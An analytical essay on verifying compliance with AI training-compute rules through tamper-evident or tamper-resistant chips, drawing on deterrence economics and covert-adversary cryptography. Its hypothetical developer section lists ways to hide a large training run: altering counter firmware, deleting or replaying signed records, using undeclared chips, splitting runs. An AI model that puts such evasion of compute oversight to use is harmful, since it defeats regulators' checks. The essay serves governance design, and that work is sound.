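# Tamper evidence and tamper resistance for AI chips held by compliance-minded developers

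## Reporting and licensing rules for large training runs

AI chips are the specialised processors that companies use to build and run large artificial-intelligence models. Because the most capable models need enormous numbers of these chips, researchers have proposed using them to check whether developers obey the law. For instance, a chip could count the computations it performs, and a regulator could compare that count with what the developer reported. But the developer owns the chip, keeps it in its own building and may have a reason to tamper with it.

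Researchers disagree about how much protection AI chips need against tampering. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call robust anti-tamper techniques essential against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should leave evidence of interference, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than aim to be absolutely tamper-proof. Part of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. A standard too weak for a hostile state may be good enough for a company that courts can fine, depending partly on the rules the company would be breaking.

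### Training runs and compute

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds text, images or other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. After each batch, the chips calculate a small change to the weights that would have improved the result. Thousands of chips share the work over a fast network for weeks or months. Frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s or similar chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

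Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP here measures the total, not speed, so a small cluster of chips can reach the same total as a large one by running longer.

Compute appeals to regulators because, as Ansari summarises the literature, it is detectable (large runs need buildings full of hardware and a great deal of power), excludable (governments can restrict who buys the chips) and quantifiable (operations can, at least in principle, be counted). Regulators use it as a proxy for a model's dangerousness, which they cannot measure directly. But training compute for the largest runs has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold that covers only frontier models in one year covers many more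 models a few years later.

### What the law asks of developers

A rule on large training runs can impose a reporting duty or a licensing duty. Under a reporting duty, the developer must tell an authority about the run but does not need its approval, while a licensing duty requires permission before the run starts. A missing or false report can still be corrected once it is discovered, but licensing is meant to prevent certain runs from happening at all. Some engineers would build licensing into the hardware. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip operates only if it holds a valid cryptographic licence.

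In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US federal government about their plans for foundation-model training runs (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. Article 52, as adopted in 2024, also gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Ansari, writing in April 2026, notes that the Act allows the threshold to be updated but gives no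 formula for doing so, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP.

Three American states have adopted that higher figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by splitting a run into stages. The text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every three months, these developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model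 and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and later replaced its text with one very close to California's. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Definitions* (2026) repeat California's 10^26 threshold and its rule on later fine-tuning. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, at 72 hours. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

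Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first of the three laws to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The threshold is again 10^26 in the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature.

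The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) creates a registration requirement for firms that resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The developer files it every two years, or sooner if the details change, rather than for each training run. The office in charge may prescribe further information, which could conceivably include compute figures, but the statute does not list them.

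The same gap appears elsewhere in the state laws. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a transparency report giving a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Neither this report nor California's list includes the amount of training compute, even though compute determines whether the law covers a developer. A hidden run could leave a report incomplete, and if it was the only run that took the firm past the threshold, regulators would not know that the law covered the firm at all.

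Federal law could still override the state rules. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these actions is a statute.

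The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, which improves the newer version's prospects. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December 2026.

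### Self-reported figures and what a chip could add

All these rules depend on a compute figure that the developer calculates itself. Ansari finds that the EU rules, the former US order and the United Kingdom's voluntary scheme all rely on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. The new state laws do not change this. National Law Review advises companies to prepare a "coverage memorandum" that records, among other things, their computing assumptions, so the company itself writes the document that settles whether the law applies. California's legislature seems to have noticed the problem, since SB 53 directs a state department to review the definitions every year with the aim of making them verifiable by parties other than the developer.

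Outsiders already have some evidence of how chips are used. Cloud companies keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long, but these don't cover developers that own their data centres. Electricity meters show that a site is busy, but the power use of AI training can look much like that of climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that classifies workloads by their power, network and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who disguises the work.

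A chip performs the operations, so it can count them directly. O'Gara and colleagues describe mechanisms that would turn these counts into reports an outsider can verify. They would also have hardware report which chips are connected to one another. This would help distinguish a single run of 10^26 operations, which crosses the threshold, from a hundred smaller runs that add up to the same total across a company's chips but each fall below it.

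Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Engineers designed them for debugging, however, and Ansari judges them the weakest of the proposed designs against an adversary, because software on the machine can access them. He would still use them in the near term for domestic regulation where the operators cooperate. One estimate he cites is that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

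### Firmware, hashes, signatures and keys

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its components. It runs beneath the developer's own programs, and manufacturers update it from time to time. Anyone who can replace it may be able to change what the chip counts and reports.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. An inspector who has the hash of the approved firmware can therefore check a copy by hashing it and comparing the two strings.

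A private key is a large secret number, which in these schemes stays inside the chip. Anyone may hold the matching public key. To make a digital signature, the chip combines its private key with the hash of a record, and an inspector uses the public key to check that the signature matches the record. Suppose a chip signs the record "chip 48,213 performed 3.5 × 10^19 operations on 3 March". If someone later changes the 3.5 to 0.5, the hash changes and the old signature no longer matches, and they cannot feasibly make a new one without the private key.

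The signature shows which key signed the record and that the record has not changed since, but not that the operation count was right to begin with. Firmware that counts only every second operation will produce a false record with a valid signature.

### A developer with 100,000 chips

Consider a hypothetical company that owns 100,000 AI chips and has declared them all to a regulator. It must report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The duty is simpler than any of the state laws and resembles the revoked federal order. Assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, a round figure in the region of what an H100 achieves in practice. The whole stock then performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. (It would pass the European threshold in under three.)

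The company wants to train a model past the threshold without reporting it. A report would prompt questions from the regulator, and might delay the run or hint at the company's plans to competitors. The company could describe the 29 days as a series of small experiments, or as time spent running older models for customers. If the chips keep signed counts, that description has to match them, which gives the company a motive to tamper with them.

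A developer could change the firmware so that the chips undercount or stop counting during a training run. It could instead alter the records afterwards, by deleting or editing some of them or by submitting old records in place of new ones. With tools and physical access, it could also modify the chips' circuit boards, for example by replacing the memory component that stores the firmware or by tapping the wires between components.

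The company could also do the entire training run on undeclared chips that the regulator doesn't know about, and the records of its declared chips could still be complete and accurate. At the assumed speed, 10,000 undeclared chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, and 50,000 would take about 58 days.

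## Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response

Designers can make a device difficult to tamper with, make tampering leave a mark, or make the device react to tampering. A device can have any one of these properties without the others.

Tamper resistance makes interference expensive, slow or difficult. Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), compares it to a bank vault, whose thick steel slows thieves down because they need heavy tools and a lot of effort. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it makes tampering too expensive for some but not all of the relevant attackers, and tamper-proof if it does so for all of them. The same casing could therefore be tamper-proof if the only likely attackers are small firms, but only tamper-resistant if they include a state.

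A device is tamper-evident if interfering with it leaves a trace that an inspector can find later. One of Weingart's examples is white paint that "bleeds" red when scratched, though it does nothing to keep anyone out. O'Gara and colleagues add that the inspector must be able to notice the attack quickly and cheaply, which matters a lot for a company with 100,000 chips. At ten minutes a chip, checking them all once would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's working time.

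Tamper response is a device's automatic reaction to detected interference, such as erasing its keys or disabling itself. Weingart likens it to a burglar alarm. Tamper response needs a sensor, such as a thin wire that is wound around the device and breaks when someone cuts through the casing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reactions ranging from deleting sensitive information to permanent self-destruction.

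### Carrying cryptographic keys

Armed forces have long had to transport the secret keys that protect their messages, and a courier or clerk could copy a key on the way. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, recounts that the Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years. Engineers then paid more attention to keys in transit and aimed to reduce the "street value" of key material to zero. Anderson writes that the carrier could be tamper-resistant, so that nobody could readily extract the key, or tamper-evident, so that any extraction would be obvious. Paper keys once travelled in tamper-evident "tattle-tale containers".

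A thief can open a tamper-evident container and copy the key, but the recipient sees the damage and asks for a new one. The stolen key is useless because nobody has encrypted anything with it yet. This works only if someone examines the container before using the key and can get a replacement. With a tamper-resistant carrier, the recipient can load the key without looking for damage, but if a thief gets through unnoticed, the navy will go on using a key that its enemy holds.

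An inspector who finds a doctored operation counter has no remedy comparable to replacing a key, because the training run has already happened. The authorities can only penalise the developer or restrict what it does with the model. Evidence of tampering with AI chips is therefore useful mainly because of the consequences it brings for the developer.

### Devices with one property and not another

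A tamper-evident seal is useful only if someone checks it. Weingart writes that a tamper-evident system needs an audit policy that people actually follow, since otherwise nobody may learn whether or when a breach occurred. If a manufacturer seals every server with tape that tears when someone opens the lid, but no inspector ever visits, the developer can open the servers whenever it likes and no inspector will see the torn tape.

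The inspector also needs something to compare the device with. In one technique that Weingart describes, the manufacturer heats an aluminium case and cools it suddenly, which covers the surface with a unique pattern of fine cracks. An inspector photographs the case and later checks it against the photograph. Without the photograph, the inspector could not tell the original case from a substitute with different cracks.

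An inspector with access and a photograph must also be able to judge what they are looking at. Anderson gives the example of guards who accompany maintenance engineers into bank computer rooms. The guards are supposed to notice if an engineer starts cutting or drilling into a security device, but Anderson doubts that a guard on the minimum wage can tell which tools a specialist should be using.

A chip that erases its key when someone opens it has tamper response, as did early models of the hardware security modules that banks use to protect customers' PINs. These modules are small computers in metal cases with their own memory for keys. According to Anderson, opening the lid of an early model cut the power to that memory, so maintenance crews destroyed the keys whenever they changed the batteries, and bank staff loaded them again afterwards. The early models had very little tamper resistance,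 since anyone could open the lid. They didn't necessarily provide lasting evidence either, because a module with its keys restored could look and work as it had before.

An AI chip could avoid this last problem if the manufacturer alone could install its signing key. The developer could not restore an erased key, and the chip's inability to sign its operation counts would be a trace. But a chip without a signing key can still do arithmetic, so the developer could go on training with it unless the response also disabled the chip.

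An attack that defeats the tamper response can also leave evidence. Weingart describes shaped charges, small explosives for precision cutting, that can pierce a package and disable its circuits before they erase the memory. The attacker then has between a few seconds and a minute to restore power and save the contents, but the device is left obviously damaged.

A log with an unexplained gap is harder to classify. Suppose a chip produces a signed record every hour and three days of records are missing. Nothing prevented the loss and the chip didn't react to it, so the log shows neither resistance nor response. A power cut or a failed component could have caused the gap, so whether it is evidence of tampering depends on what else the inspector knows. If the electricity meter shows that the server ran at full load for those three days, that rules out a power cut and makes deletion more likely.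 A maintenance report and a burnt-out part would suggest a component failure instead.

Accidental gaps in chips' records would be common in a large data centre. If each of 100,000 chips lost some records once a year, inspectors would face about 270 new gaps a day. A regulator could treat any gap that the developer fails to explain as a violation, whatever its cause. Inspectors would then not have to prove who caused the gap, but honest developers would risk being penalised for faults that they couldn't document.

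A chip can also have the opposite problem, being hard to open but showing no mark afterwards. Weingart warns that the owner of a system with only tamper resistance may never discover a break-in if the attacker works neatly and replaces the material they removed. With an AI chip, the developer is both owner and attacker, so the regulator is the one who may never find out. The developer also has plenty of time. Anderson notes that scraping away the hard epoxy around a security device should in theory damage the components inside, but that in practice patience is enough to avoid this. Even so, resistance may help if the developer has to attack every chip separately. At a hypothetical $1,000 a chip, tampering with 100,000 chips would cost $100 million.

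Tamper resistance depends only on the device. Opening a given chip takes the same tools and skill whether or not anyone ever inspects it, although some attackers may be able to afford those tools and others not. Tamper evidence also depends on an inspector, who needs access to the chip, a record of its original state and enough knowledge to interpret what they see. A regulator could buy a more resistant chip and leave it with the developer, but someone would have to keep inspecting a tamper-evident one.

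Supervision can make up for a lack of resistance. Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996) discusses a Visa security module that was weak on its own, because a service engineer could disable its protection on one visit and extract the key on the next. Banks didn't consider this a problem, because they typically kept the modules under observation and closely controlled service visits. Anderson and Kuhn were more worried about products such as pay-television cards, where the attacker has many copies and complete privacy. An AI developer with its own data centre is in much the same position as that attacker, except when inspectors are there.

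### The levels of FIPS 140

The US government has ranked protections of this kind since 1994 in FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic modules, meaning the chips, cards and boxes that store keys and encrypt data. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001) is the second version, FIPS 140-2. Its successor, FIPS 140-3, came into force in 2019. Both have four levels of increasing security. The table draws on summaries of FIPS 140-2 by Utimaco (2021), which makes security modules, and by the testing company UL in *Surveying the Physical Landscape* (2017). It draws on atsec (2019), another testing company, and AMD's *Physical Security* for FIPS 140-3.

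| Level | Physical protection in FIPS 140-2 | Physical protection in FIPS 140-3 | Property added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Production-grade components | None |
| 2 | Opaque, tamper-evident coating or enclosure; seals or pick-resistant locks on doors and removable covers | Tamper evidence; opaque covering or enclosure | Evidence |
| 3 | Resistance to penetration; tamper response at covers and doors | Strong enclosure or coating; tamper response at covers and doors; individually identifiable seals | Resistance, and response at the openings |
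| 4 | Tamper response around the whole module; protection against abnormal operating conditions | Tamper response around the whole enclosure; protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults | Response on all sides |

Tamper evidence ranks lowest of the three properties, which makes sense for a device whose main job is to keep a secret, because a bank that finds a broken seal on a module may already have lost its keys. A regulator who wants to know whether a chip's operation count is accurate can more easily accept learning about tampering later. But the regulator still depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. A developer that copied the key without leaving a trace could sign any count it liked, so a tamper-evident chip has to show attempts to extract the key as well as changes to the counter.

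A level 2 certificate may also provide less assurance than it seems to, because FIPS 140-2 allowed a pick-resistant lock instead of a seal on a door, and a skilfully picked lock may show no sign of tampering. Where a plain seal is used, an attacker could break it and fit an identical one. The identifiable seals at level 3 of FIPS 140-3 have unique numbers, so an inspector can spot a replacement if someone recorded the original number.

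According to Anderson, IBM engineers proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the lowest three and the highest. This left a large gap between levels 3 and 4. Experts could often attack level 3 devices easily, while level 4 was very demanding. IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4. Anderson and his students studied it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware.

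Researchers found a way to attack the banking software that most owners of the 4758 ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could send the 4758 a series of valid commands that made it leak PINs or keys. This kind of attack never touches the casing, so the casing can neither resist it nor show that it happened. Similarly, a seal on an AI server would not show that the developer had loaded altered firmware over the network.

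Physical protection for AI chips is at an early stage. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs intensive cooling, which makes any sealed enclosure harder to design. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes affordable tamper evidence and response for such chips as an unsolved problem and finds little evidence so far of practical success.

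### Minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts

How much protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a report on this by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes three contexts, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues quote:

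- In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to being discovered.
- In a covertly adversarial context, they are more willing to spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial context, they are willing to spend very large resources and don't care whether anyone finds out.

The definitions combine the attacker's budget with its willingness to be discovered, and the usefulness of tamper evidence depends on that willingness. A seal may deter a covert violator, which will break a rule only if it expects to stay undetected. An open violator will break the rule even if everyone will know, so it can cut the seal, and only tamper resistance or tamper response will hinder it.

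A covert violator with a large budget can also spend it on hiding the traces. Weingart already knew of several incidents in which people had counterfeited holographic seals. Tamper evidence against a covert violator therefore has to make it hard to open the device and then restore its original appearance, even if opening it is easy.

CNAS calls tamper-evident chips a promising and relatively feasible next step, and says they could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing to reduce the need for inspections. CNAS still names tamper evidence, alongside tamper-proofing, as the main technical challenge.

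Relying on inspections is realistic for a data centre in the regulator's own country, but much less so for chips exported to a rival state. CNAS also wants a way to track who owns data-centre chips, since inspectors can't check seals on chips they don't know about. Even if inspectors have access, tamper evidence is not sufficient against a developer willing to break the rules openly, which could show them the broken seals and carry on. Tamper evidence also depends on the developer being one that would rather obey than be caught. CNAS explicitly includes companies trying to evade regulations in its use of "adversary", and a company that expects fines or lawsuits has some reason to hide any violation.

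## The compliance-minded developer and the argument from deterrence

The claim that a company's chips need only be tamper-evident rests on the company's fear of penalties. It applies to compliance-minded developers, meaning AI firms within reach of the law that break a rule only if they expect to gain more than the penalty would cost them. Such a firm may look for the cheapest way round a rule, and it will tamper with its chips if tampering looks profitable. But because it weighs the costs first, a regulator can influence it by raising them.

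### Five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The developer would rather comply with the rule than break it and pay the penalty.
2. Tampering with a chip leaves a trace.
3. Somebody finds the trace and proves the violation in time for a penalty to matter.
4. The authorities can collect the penalty, and it outweighs the developer's gain even after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.
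5. Any harm the developer does before detection is tolerable.

If all five premises are true, tamper evidence is sufficient. The regulator can let the developer keep chips that are easy to open, because the developer will choose not to open them. Premise 5 is needed because deterrence sometimes fails. A company may misjudge the odds or believe it has found a trick that inspectors don't know, and the public then bears any harm that occurs before inspectors catch the company.

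Deterrence works through the developer's beliefs. An excellent inspection method that the company has never heard of may catch it but won't deter it.

The argument from deterrence assumes that tampering leaves a trace. This requires some tamper resistance, because the signing key and the seals have to withstand attack even if the rest of the device doesn't. The argument also applies only to declared chips.

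### Becker's condition

The deterrence calculation comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) proposed that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker included tax evasion and other white-collar offences, so his theory extends easily to companies.

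Suppose that an offence brings in an income Y, that the probability of conviction is p, and that the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f. Becker writes the offender's expected utility as:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here U measures how much the offender values a given income. A company that cares only about its average profit values every dollar equally, so it expects to make Y − pf from the offence. If obeying the law would bring in a smaller income, and G is the difference between that income and Y, the company obeys when:

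p × f > G

The expected penalty must exceed the gain. For AI chips, the detection probability p is the chance of both finding a violation and proving it.

Suppose the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips would gain $200 million by hiding its training run. If the chance of detection is 50% and the penalty is $500 million, the expected penalty is $250 million, so the company reports the run. If the chance of detection is only 30%, perhaps because inspectors struggle to tell tampering from ordinary faults, the expected penalty falls to $150 million and the company tampers. The regulator would then have to raise the penalty above $667 million to deter it.

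In these sums, the company keeps its $200 million even if inspectors catch it. A regulator might also be able to take away the gain, for example by making the company delete the model. At a detection probability of 30%, the company would then have a 70% chance of gaining $200 million and a 30% chance of losing $500 million. On average it would lose $10 million, so it would narrowly prefer to comply. But the company would have to delete every copy of the model before it had profited much from using it.

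The condition also depends on the company's attitude to risk. When two penalties have the same expected value, a cautious company will fear a rare, heavy one more than a likely, light one. A company that likes risk will be more sensitive to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and shows that this would follow if offenders preferred risk. A start-up that will fail unless its next model succeeds may well prefer risk, in which case better inspections would deter it more than higher fines.

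Enforcement costs, however, favour heavier punishment over catching more offenders. Inspectors and courts cost money, whereas a fine mostly transfers money from the offender to the state. Becker finds that if offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely heavily. For AI chips, this would mean rare inspections and enormous fines, which would work only if companies could pay them and courts were willing to impose them.

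### Covert adversaries in cryptography

Cryptographers developed a similar idea in work on secure multiparty computation, which lets parties who distrust one another calculate a joint result without revealing their private data. For example, two companies could learn which of them pays higher wages without disclosing the wages.

Researchers had usually designed such protocols to withstand one of two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious opponent may do anything. Assuming semi-honesty gives too little protection in many settings, and protocols that withstand malicious opponents tend to be slow.

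Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced an adversary between the semi-honest one, which follows the protocol, and the malicious one, which may break it in any way. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but only if it can avoid being caught. They argue that this describes many companies and institutions in business, finance, politics and diplomacy, because the embarrassment and bad press of being caught would do them too much harm.

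Aumann and Lindell give each protocol a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If an opponent's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability q, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × q. With ε = 1/2, an opponent whose cheating is certain to work has at least a 50% chance of being caught. An opponent that cheats undetected may still learn the other parties' secrets.

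Parties who accept this risk can use a much faster protocol. In one design, one party prepares several encrypted versions of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct. Three versions, along with a precaution to protect the inputs, give a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten give about 0.9. An inspector who opens a random sample of servers would rely on the same principle, because the developer can't know in advance which ones the inspector will choose.

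Aumann and Lindell also require that no honest party ever be accused of cheating, which is harder than spotting a suspicious pattern. Suppose a cheat biases an electronic coin toss so that heads comes up twice as often as tails. The bias is obvious over thousands of tosses, but an honest party might also have produced any single head. A missing hour in one chip's records is similarly weak evidence on its own. For deterrence to work, inspectors need evidence that distinguishes a guilty company from an honest one with faulty equipment.

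Aumann and Lindell define security against covert adversaries in three versions. In the strictest, a cheat who is caught learns nothing from cheating. They compare a weaker version, in which the cheat keeps what it learned, to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Tamper evidence on AI chips resembles the weaker version, because the model already exists by the time an inspector finds signs of tampering. Confiscating what the developer gained would bring it closer to the strictest version.

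The cryptographic definition guarantees a certain probability of detection but does not include a penalty, so users must judge whether that probability is enough to deter anyone. Becker's condition shows how large the penalty must be. If ε is 1/2 and the opponent keeps what it gains, the penalty for exposure must be more than twice the gain.

### Applying the argument to AI chips

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the idea of covert adversaries to AI hardware. They propose adding a separate processor, inside a protective enclosure, to monitor each AI chip's work. They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what chips have already done, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. For promises about future use, they also want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before its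 owner can break such a promise.

The threat model for domestic oversight treats AI developers as covert adversaries. It assumes that a company would involve only a few trusted people in a violation, because any employee might become a whistleblower. If inspectors make random visits, the company must either hide physical tampering very well or limit it to a few devices that it can plausibly report as lost or unavailable.

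Such excuses would often be believable, since AI chips and the equipment around them fail frequently. Petrie and Aarne note that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

Petrie and Aarne expect companies to favour methods they can deny or explain away. For example, a company might exploit a firmware flaw or an ambiguity in how the monitoring software classifies workloads. It might also secretly connect clusters of chips it had declared separate. None of these necessarily requires opening an enclosure.

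For this reason, the two authors want the system to withstand non-invasive attacks, since a company that found one could repeat it across all its chips. They rely on tamper evidence only for invasive attacks, in which someone physically opens or alters the device.

Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of corporate deception. Dozens of employees took part in technical changes that made cars pass tests they should have failed. The case shows that a large, regulated company may cheat systematically, but the number of employees involved fits poorly with the expectation that fear of whistleblowers will keep the number of conspirators small.

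Ansari reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about which attackers call for which standard. His preprint, which has a single author, sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | Attacker | Likely attacks | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Altering weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in licence checks | Circumvention costs more than compliance |
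| 2 | Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions | Selective physical attacks, such as inferring keys from power use or disturbing the voltage | Circumvention costs more than compliance |
| 3 | States with specialised laboratories | Editing circuits, reverse engineering, inserting backdoors during manufacture | An attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thus asks for protections that are hard to circumvent where the attacker is a company, and relies on tamper evidence only where the attacker is a state. This conflicts with the claim that tamper evidence is enough for companies. His reasoning rests partly on the attackers' different capabilities. A state's laboratory can defeat almost any protection on a single chip, though it couldn't plausibly do so on thousands of chips one by one. A company would likely attack mostly software and firmware, and engineers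 can largely stop those attacks with existing techniques.

The tiers fit poorly with his general recommendation of tamper-evident hardware, and they give no reason to think that evidence of tampering deters companies less than states. If anything, it should deter companies more, because a domestic regulator can fine them in a way that nobody can fine a state.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the cost of circumvention includes the expected penalty. Let C be what the developer spends on the tampering itself. The developer then complies when:

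C + p × f > G

In the earlier example with a 30% detection probability, the expected penalty was $150 million and the gain was $200 million, so the company tampered. If tampering also costs $1,000 for each of its 100,000 chips, the total expected cost rises to $250 million and the company complies. Tamper resistance and penalties can therefore each make up for weakness in the other. Petrie and Aarne similarly call a system secure enough when circumventing it costs most actors more than they gain, and they count inspections and whistleblower incentives towards that cost, along with physical protection.

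The two positions are close on firmware. Ansari would protect it with signed updates and a start-up process that rejects unapproved code, and Petrie and Aarne also want to prevent firmware attacks rather than only record them. They differ mainly over physical tampering by companies. Petrie and Aarne would accept evidence that it happened, while Ansari wants it to be expensive.

O'Gara and colleagues put more weight on the developer's gain. They want robust protection partly because the potential power of large models may give some actors a strong incentive to evade hardware controls. In Becker's terms, a penalty that once deterred evasion will no longer do so if the gain grows enough and the penalty stays the same.

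The gain from cheating also depends on what a company believes about its competitors. O'Gara and colleagues warn that organisations may race ahead if they suspect others of breaking the rules, for fear of falling behind. Reliable evidence that competitors are complying would reduce that fear, and so reduce the gain. Inspecting the whole industry could therefore help deter each company by increasing its own risk of detection and by reassuring it about the others.

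### Cloud records, audits and whistleblowers

Domestic regulators may not need special hardware. Ansari argues that they can already enforce reporting rules like those in the EU's AI Act and the revoked US order by using cloud providers as intermediaries. Providers can keep billing records, classify workloads, check customers' identities and suspend rule-breakers' accounts. Petrie and Aarne also accept that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how companies use chips under domestic rules. The case for Petrie and Aarne's own hardware is strongest for international agreements, where there may be no intermediary that every side trusts.

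The objection has merit because the value of tamper evidence depends on how much it raises the chance of detection. If audits, tips from staff and cloud records already gave a 50% chance of catching the company in the example, a penalty of $500 million would deter it without any changes to its chips. Regulators could also start using these sources years before manufacturers had designed and sold enough new hardware.

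Regulating through cloud providers resembles the rules against money laundering, under which banks check their customers and report suspicious transactions. Criminals split large deposits into smaller ones to stay below reporting thresholds, and a developer could similarly divide a training run between providers. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, of the language model BLOOM, whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In theory, its developers could have disguised the run as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Providers would struggle to notice this without sharing information about their customers.

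A developer that runs its own data centres has no intermediary, and it employs the people who know what the chips were doing. An outside auditor can check whether the company's records are consistent, but a careful company can falsify them consistently. Signed counts from the chips would give the auditor a record that the company couldn't alter as easily.

Google is an extreme case because, as Petrie and Aarne note, it trains its models on accelerators of its own design, while most other developers use Nvidia's. If the chip designer holds the keys that authorise firmware, a company in Google's position could approve a deceptive version itself. A regulator would then need some control over the keys or an independent check of the firmware, because tamper evidence shows only unauthorised changes.

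Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. A month-long run on 100,000 chips is hard to hide from the staff who operate them, and a single employee with the right documents may know more than any sensor could detect. But regulators can't rely on a whistleblower coming forward, and the company may deny the allegation. Hardware records would help investigators check a tip, and the tip would help them decide which chips to examine. This suggests that tamper evidence is most useful for developers with their own data centres, as a supplement to audits and testimony.

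### Actors that penalties may not reach

The argument treats the developer as a single decision-maker that suffers the consequences of its choices. Real violations may involve people, companies or machines that don't fit this description.

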